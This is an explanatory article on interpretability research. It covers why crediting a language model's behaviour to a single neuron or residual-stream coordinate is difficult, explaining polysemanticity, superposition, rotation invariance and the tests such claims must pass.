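# Crediting a model's behaviour to a single neuron or dimension: polysemanticity, misleading rankings and the tests a claim must pass

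## What it means to credit a behaviour to one neuron or dimension

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and computes with them. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list, often thousands of numbers long, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this list a representation and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, researchers try to connect the numbers to things people recognise, such as a sentiment, a topic or a refusal.

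In the simplest case, a single number would correspond to a single concept, such as toxicity. Someone might find an entry in the list that goes up when the text is hostile and name it the toxicity neuron. If that number alone carried toxicity, a company could monitor it and turn it down when it rose. Whether it makes sense to call this entry "the neuron for toxicity" depends on where it sits in the network and on what "for" means.

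### Coordinates and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the vector is a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write as

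vector after layer ℓ = embedding + all attention updates so far + all MLP updates so far

Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. The residual stream is the running total that starts from the embedding, and each entry in it is a coordinate, or dimension. Coordinates are the first kind of unit that people credit with a behaviour.

MLP neurons are the other kind. An MLP expands the token's vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to them, and converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden unit is a neuron. In older designs a neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Many modern models use a gated design instead, most often one called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, give what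 a single SwiGLU neuron adds to the residual stream when the incoming vector is x:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so w_gate · x and w_in · x are each a single number. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. The Swish term is the gate, and the term beside it is the up-projection. Their product is the neuron's activation, a single number that multiplies the output vector w_out, which is fixed once training ends. A neuron can therefore respond to many things in its input, but it can only push the residual stream along one line. The activation sets how far and in which direction.

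A neuron of this kind can "fire" with a positive or negative activation, and different combinations of inputs can produce the same sign. If the gate's weighted sum is 2 and the up-projection is 3, the activation is about 5.3. With an up-projection of −3 it is −5.3, which pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. If the two numbers are −2 and −3, the activation is positive again, but only about 0.7. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, whose output vector promotes the word "again". Its activations were clearly related to "again" only when both numbers were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. A search for the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed the pattern.

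### Which axes mean something

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. A representation with two coordinates could have two features, A and B, represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate would then detect A perfectly, and the second would do the same for B.

Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees moves A to (0.71, 0.71) and B to (−0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate is now 0.71 for both features, so anyone who examined it alone would conclude that it does not distinguish A from B.

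The model can still behave as it did before the rotation, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, and its weights can be changed to compensate. Suppose that layer used to pick out A with the weights (1, 0), which score 1 on A and 0 on B. Changing the weights to (0.71, 0.71) gives the same scores, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on A and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 on B. The two models behave identically, but the second coordinate is the B detector in one and a blend of A and B in the other. Which of the two a researcher has is an accident, and no experiment on the models' outputs could tell them apart.

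The trick fails inside an MLP because ReLU acts on each number separately, so rotating the neurons changes the computation. Applying ReLU to the rotated B removes its negative entry, leaving (0, 0.71). Rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), where the original model had (0, 1). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that something about the architecture makes those axes different from other directions in the space. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but on their account word embeddings and the residual stream do not. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons, but they may still fail to do so, for instance because of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions.

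The argument for two coordinates and one linear layer extends to real transformers. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating a transformer's entire residual stream leaves its output unchanged, provided that the model uses RMSNorm, a common operation that rescales each vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the rescaling. Theměthod rotates the embeddings and every matrix that adds to the stream, and applies the reverse rotation to every matrix that takes its input from the stream. The proof also covers gated MLPs, because the input matrices undo the rotation before the nonlinearity and the output matrix restores it afterwards.

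Engineers routinely rotate a model's coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues chose rotations that gathered most of the variation into some of the coordinates and then deleted the rest, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks without further training. *DartQuant* (2025) uses rotations to reduce the error from storing a model's numbers at low precision. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated a 200-million-parameter model at random. Its loss, the measure of prediction error, barely moved from its baseline of 3.02, and retraining the model from a different random start changed it more.

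There are exceptions. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. That direction is a diagonal rather than a coordinate axis, and one can fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which some models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, with a separate learned scale for each coordinate. In these models the rotation changes the function, so the architecture itself makes the coordinates special.

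Training can also make some coordinates differ from others even when the architecture treats them all alike. Elhage and colleagues investigated why some residual-stream coordinates in trained models, the outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the others, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error and were left suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one. The alignment with particular coordinates appears to be a by-product, however, because a model learned just as well when Elhage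 and colleagues forced it to communicate between layers through randomly rotated axes.

A coordinate can be unusual without having a meaning. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared small, independently trained transformers and found that they computed the same function, but that their residual streams differed by essentially a random rotation. If this also holds for large models, a finding such as "coordinate 1,512 tracks sentiment" applies at best to one training run.

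Papers use "neuron" in different senses, which hides much of this. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it for any single entry of any vector in the network, including the residual stream. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, consider the word meaningless where the basis is not privileged. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reserve it for hidden units of an MLP. This narrow usage is better, with "coordinate" for an entry of the residual stream or an embedding, and "unit" for statements that apply to both neurons and coordinates. Readers who see "neuron" in a headline should check which of the two the researchers measured.

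### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose someone has found a promising unit and says that it is the neuron for toxicity. That could mean any or all of the following:

1. The unit responds to toxic text.
2. It responds to little else.
3. The model uses that response when it does something about toxicity, such as refusing or producing an insult.
4. No other unit does the same work.

People also use the informal label "master neuron" for a single unit that supposedly controls a whole behaviour. Anyone who calls a unit this is making all four claims, but most of the evidence offered bears on only one or two of them.

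The easiest claim to show is that the unit responds to toxic text, since this takes only a set of toxic texts on which it is active. Showing that it responds to little else means searching through text that is not toxic, and there is far more of that. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured the two separately for 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 had written a short description of each neuron and rated these descriptions among its best. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description. Of the phrases that activated it, only half fitted. Descriptions of neurons have improved since then, and Tigges and colleagues report far better ones for a 2026 model, but a high score on one measure still does not guarantee a high score on the other.

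Neither number says anything about use. A unit can track toxicity faithfully while the rest of the network ignores it, as a thermometer on the wall tracks the temperature without being wired to the boiler. To find out, one has to interfere with the unit, and there are three common ways to do so. A researcher ablates a unit by replacing its value with zero, its average or its value on some other input, to see what changes. Activation patching means copying the unit's value from one run of the model into another, to see whether the behaviour follows. Steering means adding to or raising an internal value in order to change the output. In each case the quantity of interest is a difference, which Mueller and colleagues call the indirect effect:

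effect = (output measure in the normal run) − (output measure with the unit's value changed)

Huang and colleagues also did this. For a neuron described as responding to years, for example, one can give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the one it had for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match that year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested carried the described concepts to the output.

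A claim that the model uses a neuron or dimension is also incomplete unless it names the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes such statements less general. For claims about neurons, that loss of generality seems worth accepting. A unit that matters when the model classifies comments as toxic may not matter when it writes toxic comments, and the label "the toxicity neuron" doesn't distinguish between the two tasks.

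Steering can mislead about what a neuron normally does. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If that vector happens to point towards insults, forcing the activation to a huge value will produce insults, whatever the neuron normally responds to and even if it is never active when the unsteered model is rude. Successful steering therefore shows only that the neuron can change the behaviour. Ablation or patching on ordinary inputs is a better test of whether it ordinarily does.

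The remaining claim, that no other unit plays the same role, is about the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers ablate an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, and Barez and colleagues warn that many behaviours run through several redundant pathways. So if an ablation changes nothing, the unit may have played no part in the behaviour, or other units may have compensated for its loss. An ablation that destroys the behaviour is ambiguous too. If a behaviour depends on five neurons in sequence, removing any one of them destroys it, so five researchers could each test a different neuron and conclude that it alone was responsible. Researchers can't rule this out by experimenting on a single unit and have to test the others as well.

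### Two senses of "polysemantic"

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it fails the requirement that it respond to little else. Most define the term by what activates the unit. Bereska and Gavves, for example, describe a neuron that responds to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that adds a causal condition. They call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large on inputs with either of two distinct concepts, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both.

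The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic in the first sense. But if altering it changes what the model does about cats and not what it does about cars, because later layers don't use its response to cars, then it is not polysemantic in the causal sense, at least with respect to cats and cars. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the neuron polysemantic.

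Tigges and colleagues point out that both senses also depend on what counts as one concept. A neuron that responds to "Monday" and "March" has two meanings if weekdays and months are separate concepts, but one if both belong to a single calendar concept. They put the neuron's role in the computation first and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

The rotated coordinate from the earlier example is polysemantic on either definition. It has the value 0.71 for both A and B, and setting it to zero cuts the model's score for each from 1 to 0.5. In the unrotated model, which behaves identically, setting the second coordinate to zero cuts the score for B to 0 and leaves the score for A at 1.

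## Why one coordinate usually carries several meanings

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) traces the first explicit reports of units with several meanings to work on image classifiers in 2016 and 2017, and adds new examples. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe to boats. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

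Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true of the same network. The distinction matters when interpreting a single coordinate, because the explanations have different implications for what else the coordinate will respond to and whether a better choice of axes would separate the meanings.

### An arbitrary basis

In the residual stream, the simplest explanation is that nothing in the architecture ties features to the axes. Rotating two features by 45 degrees put both on each coordinate, and the mixing is far more thorough with thousands of dimensions. A random direction of length 1 in d dimensions has an entry of about 1/√d on each coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64, or roughly 0.016.

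Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates and 50 features are active at once, each with strength 1 and its own random direction. One feature moves a given coordinate up or down by about 0.016, while the other 49 together typically move it by about 0.11. Someone watching only that coordinate would hardly notice the feature switching on, but could easily detect it with a weighted sum over all the coordinates.

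If this were the whole explanation, a single coordinate would respond weakly to nearly everything, and the inputs that activate it most strongly would rarely form a clean group. The right rotation would also remove the mixing entirely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) doesn't count this case as superposition, however mixed the coordinates look, because the feature directions are still at right angles to each other.

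MLP neurons need another explanation because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. The dog-nose neuron and its GPT-2 counterpart are both MLP neurons.

### More features than dimensions

A network with more features than dimensions can't give each feature its own axis, or even put them all at right angles to each other. It could either drop the extra features or represent them along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out which of these outcomes training would produce.

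The input x is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, with only m numbers, and the model then tries to rebuild the input from it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and the bias b lets the model subtract a little from each result. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

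loss = sum over features of I_i × (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the others, because an extra feature always adds more error through interference than it removes. The model with the ReLU does the same when most features are active most of the time. As the features become sparser, it begins to store more of them than it has dimensions. In runs with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions before the more important ones did, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

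The opposite pair is the easiest arrangement to check by hand. Suppose a single dimension stores two features, A and B, as h = A − B. Then ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B, unless both are present and cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the average error when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. Storing only A gives an average error of p, because the model is wrong whenever B is present. Storing both gives 2p², because the model is wrong about both features when they coincide. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the average error is 0.01 when storing only A and 0.0002 when storing both. Sharing the dimension stops reducing the error once each feature is present half the time.

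### Three features in two dimensions

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained models. One such arrangement is A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate then reads 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. With no bias, and with features that are either 0 or 1, the possible cases are these:

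| Features present | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Rebuilt values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is alone, comparing h with the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the model recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the model recovers A and B at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could distinguish that case from an empty input.

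These failures are rare if the features are rare. Suppose each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly two then occur together with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, about 3 times in 10,000, and all three occur together once in a million. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015, whereas a model that gave A and B an axis each and dropped C would have an error of 0.01. If each feature were present half the time, the triangle's error would rise to 0.56, and dropping C would give a lower error of 0.5.

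A list of top examples for the first coordinate would make it look like a perfect A detector, because its highest values all come from inputs that contain A alone. At −0.5 the input contains B or C, but the coordinate alone doesn't show which. Ablation would seem to confirm the label, because setting the coordinate to zero removes A completely. It also cuts the model's reading of B and C from 1 to 0.75, but a researcher would find this out only by testing B and C. Rotating the axes doesn't fix the problem, since at most one of the three directions can lie on an axis.

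### Which meanings end up together

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Where there was room, the trained models put features that tended to occur together at right angles. Interference was instead between features that never occurred together, which often pointed in opposite directions. This makes sense because interference does little harm when the features are never active at the same time.

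On this account, the different things a unit responds to should seldom appear in the same text. If a supposed toxicity neuron also responds to Korean, for example, testing it on comments from an English-language forum may not reveal this.

Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which made the hidden units neurons with a privileged basis. The features then lined up with neurons in a structured way. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as sparsity rose. The same model could contain both kinds of neuron, so finding one that represents a single feature is weak evidence that the others do too.

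These findings all come from very small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks. In 2026 some researchers argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for what people see in language models.

### Which features get a dimension to themselves

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget and ask how a model should spend it. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies. If w_i is the direction that represents the feature, then

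C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / sum over all features j of (w_i · w_j)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

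To minimise its loss, a model should keep giving capacity to a feature until the next bit would reduce the loss just as much elsewhere. Some features are so important that they get a full dimension before reaching that point. Others are so unimportant that the model ignores them, because even a little capacity would help more elsewhere. Only the features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

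Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small model whose neurons square their inputs. Let v be a feature's importance and λ a cutoff, which depends on how many dimensions there are to share out. The solution also involves the kurtosis k, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. When k is above 3:

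- a feature with v above λ gets a dimension to itself;
- a feature with v between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ shares;
- a feature with v below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing.

Sparser features share dimensions over a wider range of importance. A feature that is absent half the time and normally distributed around zero when present has a kurtosis of 6, and such features share dimensions if their importance lies between 0.4λ and λ. If they are absent 99% of the time, their kurtosis is 300 and the lower limit falls to about λ/150. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

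Importance here means how much a feature helps to reduce the training loss, which may differ from how much it matters to a researcher. Whether a text is in French affects the prediction of almost every word in it, so representing this cleanly reduces the loss a lot. A concept such as blackmail is rare, so representing it improves few predictions. If real models behave like the toy model, the concepts that people most want to adjust with a single coordinate are among the less likely to have their own.

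In the residual stream, a feature may have a whole dimension to itself and still not show up clearly on any one coordinate, because a rotation can spread it across several coordinates without changing its capacity.

### Mixing by accident

Features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied an autoencoder much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on activations that pushes each feature onto as few neurons as possible.

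The weights start out random, so for each feature some neuron has the largest weight. The penalty pulls the feature's weights towards zero with equal force, while the push away from zero is proportional to the weight. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero. Eventually one neuron represents the feature, most likely the one that started with the largest weight. If the same neuron started with the largest weight for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

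If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere with each other, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, and the ReLU at the output separates them. This arrangement doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't undo it.

One can estimate how often this happens. Among n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A given pair has the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, and half of those collisions have opposite signs. That makes roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. In a preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, the group trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the formula matched the results fairly well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a model with 256 neurons, and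 4 in a model with 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. To bring the expected number below one, a model with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons.

The second meaning of such a neuron lies on the negative side of its range, so someone reading it should look at both ends. The pairing should also be arbitrary, so a model trained from a different random start would pair dogs with something else. In superposition, however, which features share a neuron depends strongly on which ones occur together in the data. Comparing several training runs might therefore help distinguish the two causes.

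One weakness of the set-up is that no two features appeared together in the training data. A commenter on the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features appeared together often enough. The reply was that unrelated features rarely do so in practice, but that the prediction was worth testing. Another weakness, as the report acknowledges, is that the activation penalty isn't common in modern training. The report also doesn't establish how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

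### Mixing that improves predictions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a neuron can carry several meanings even without superposition. While trying to train superposition away, they built models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out overlapping directions, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

A neuron can carry several meanings, even without superposition, because this improves the model's predictions. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in that case but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between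 two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The calculation relies on cross-entropy, the training loss for language models, which measures how much probability the model gave to the correct token. The advantage can disappear under squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models whose neurons each carry a single meaning.

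This case is the hardest for someone reading a single unit, because the neuron has exactly the same value for A and B, so no threshold can distinguish them. In the triangle, the largest positive values belonged to A alone, and in an accidental pairing the sign separates the two features.

### Other reasons a unit can look mixed

The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features can be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the neurons, the network can represent features nonlinearly, or its representations can be compositional.

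Because networks are nonlinear, a direction can have one meaning at ordinary activation sizes and another at extreme ones. Black and colleagues multiplied the activations in one layer of an image classifier by a constant, which changes the length of the vector but not its direction. The classifier's label for a picture of a cougar changed to "cheetah" because the scaling had pushed some later neurons across their thresholds. The meaning of a single coordinate can change in the same way when someone raises it to ten times its usual value.

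Sometimes a neuron appears to have several meanings because a word does. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition confuse neurons that respond to several concepts with neurons that respond to a single word with several senses. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans may be responding only to the word, even though the difference in topics makes it look polysemantic.

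Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the mixing in a real model.

### Early measurements of how mixed neurons are

Two studies from 2023 shaped what people expected of neurons in language models. Both worked with models that are tiny by current standards.

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those neurons' activations as a combination of a few active features from a larger learned dictionary. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features. One team member scored how interpretable the neurons and features were, without knowing which were which. The samples covered each unit's full activation range, because many neurons seem to have one meaning at high activations but several at lower ones.

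The rater scored 412 such intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. An automated test also favoured the features. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to guess which output tokens the unit promoted. Its guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

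One learned feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron came close to matching it. The feature's direction had sizeable entries on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The neuron whose activity followed the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have missed that it had a feature for Arabic. Bricken and colleagues remark that grouping languages this way would make sense under superposition, since a text is rarely in two languages at once.

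The gap between neurons and features is large, but the ratings came from one person and covered only one layer of one very small model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people. Their results were more varied. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature.

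Some of these neurons seemed to respond to only one thing. One responded to French text and little else, apart from things like French names in other languages. When Gurnee and colleagues set such a neuron to zero in the smallest model, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%, while its loss on other text hardly changed. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so each neuron may contribute less. Whatever the reason, a neuron can detect French well without being the only thing the model relies on. Gurnee and colleagues don't call these neurons monosemantic, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to show up in any sample of text.

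The results were different in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A second-layer neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who labelled it from those examples would have concluded that it detects those German words.

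The model could still use these neurons together. Three of them, from one layer, all responded to "social security", but each also responded to other phrases, some more strongly, and those phrases differed from neuron to neuron. Adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data, which none of the three could do alone.

However, a group of neurons can do better than any single one without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for living female soccer players. A model might have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. As with "social security", each would do badly alone and the three would do well together, but here each neuron would have only one meaning.

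## The dispute over how many meanings neurons carry in current models

After 2023, most researchers studying the internals of language models switched from examining single neurons to training sparse autoencoders or similar tools. In 2026, several groups returned to the neurons of newer, larger models and reported that they were much easier to interpret than people had assumed. The best-known claim is that about nine in ten neurons have one main function. Critics have replied that such results depend on the measure and texts used, and that a model can still be very hard to understand even if its neurons are easy to interpret.

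### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers had mostly built circuits from learned features rather than neurons, which they believed were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons would work as well, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

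Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Harder versions put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is the raw number that the model gives a token before converting it into a probability. For each version of the task, Arora and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on this score, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

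faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

They also ablated the circuit, left the rest of the model intact, and put the resulting score into the same formula to get what they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores 4, and scores 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit scores 3.6 by itself and the rest of the model scores 0.4 without it, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

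Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, and were about as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had treated each entry of the MLP's output, after its conversion back to the width of the residual stream, as a neuron. Using the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse-autoencoder features.

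This is good evidence that neurons are usable building blocks, but it leaves open how many meanings each one has. A neuron in the agreement circuit may do something unrelated in other texts, and the experiment wouldn't reveal it. Grammatical number also matters in nearly every English sentence. If current models behave like the toy models, features this useful are the most likely to get their own neurons, so a rarer concept would be a harder test.

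Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question, from which they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations of the whole group by a constant changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

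One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions whose answer was a state capital, and in most of them they could make the model answer with the state instead. So a fairly modern model does contain single neurons with a clear role. However, selecting neurons by hand is a weakness, because the other 234 neurons were also part of the circuit and leaving them out makes it look tidier than it is.

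### Second thoughts about the classic examples

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to produce evidence that persuaded people of superposition, but withdrew some of it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

The 2020 article *Zoom In*, by Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads this combination. The article showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

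The dog neurons apparently detect symmetrical objects facing the camera rather than dogs, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. A car seen from the front is one such object, so its signal passes through these neurons and then to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata's group found this by tracing gradients and ablating parts of the circuit.

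The original mistake arose because researchers identified what a neuron responded to by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contains far more dogs than cars, so the search got stuck on pictures of dogs. A similar error affected the neuron that was supposed to respond to both cats and cars. According to 高, its positive activations come from V shapes, such as a fox's face, a flame or the water jets of a fireboat, and its negative activations come from round objects, such as balls and wheels. On this reading, the neuron has a single, geometrical meaning that people had missed.

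Cammarata also argues that InceptionV1 was a bad network to generalise from. In 2019 almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader neurons, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

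In a more extreme test, Cammarata shrank a curve-detecting layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition would seem to predict neurons that are hard to interpret, but all ten were interpretable. One of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. However, curves are very common in photographs. A layer full of rare features would have been a better test, because those were the kind that shared dimensions in the toy models.

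The corrections remove two of the most famous examples of unrelated concepts sharing neurons. They don't show that superposition never happens, and because they concern neurons in an image classifier, they provide little evidence about how polysemantic a language model's neurons are.

### Counting jobs in language models

Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

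Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two jobs each. The two jobs may be related, as with V shapes and round shapes, but they needn't be, and setting the neuron to zero removes both.

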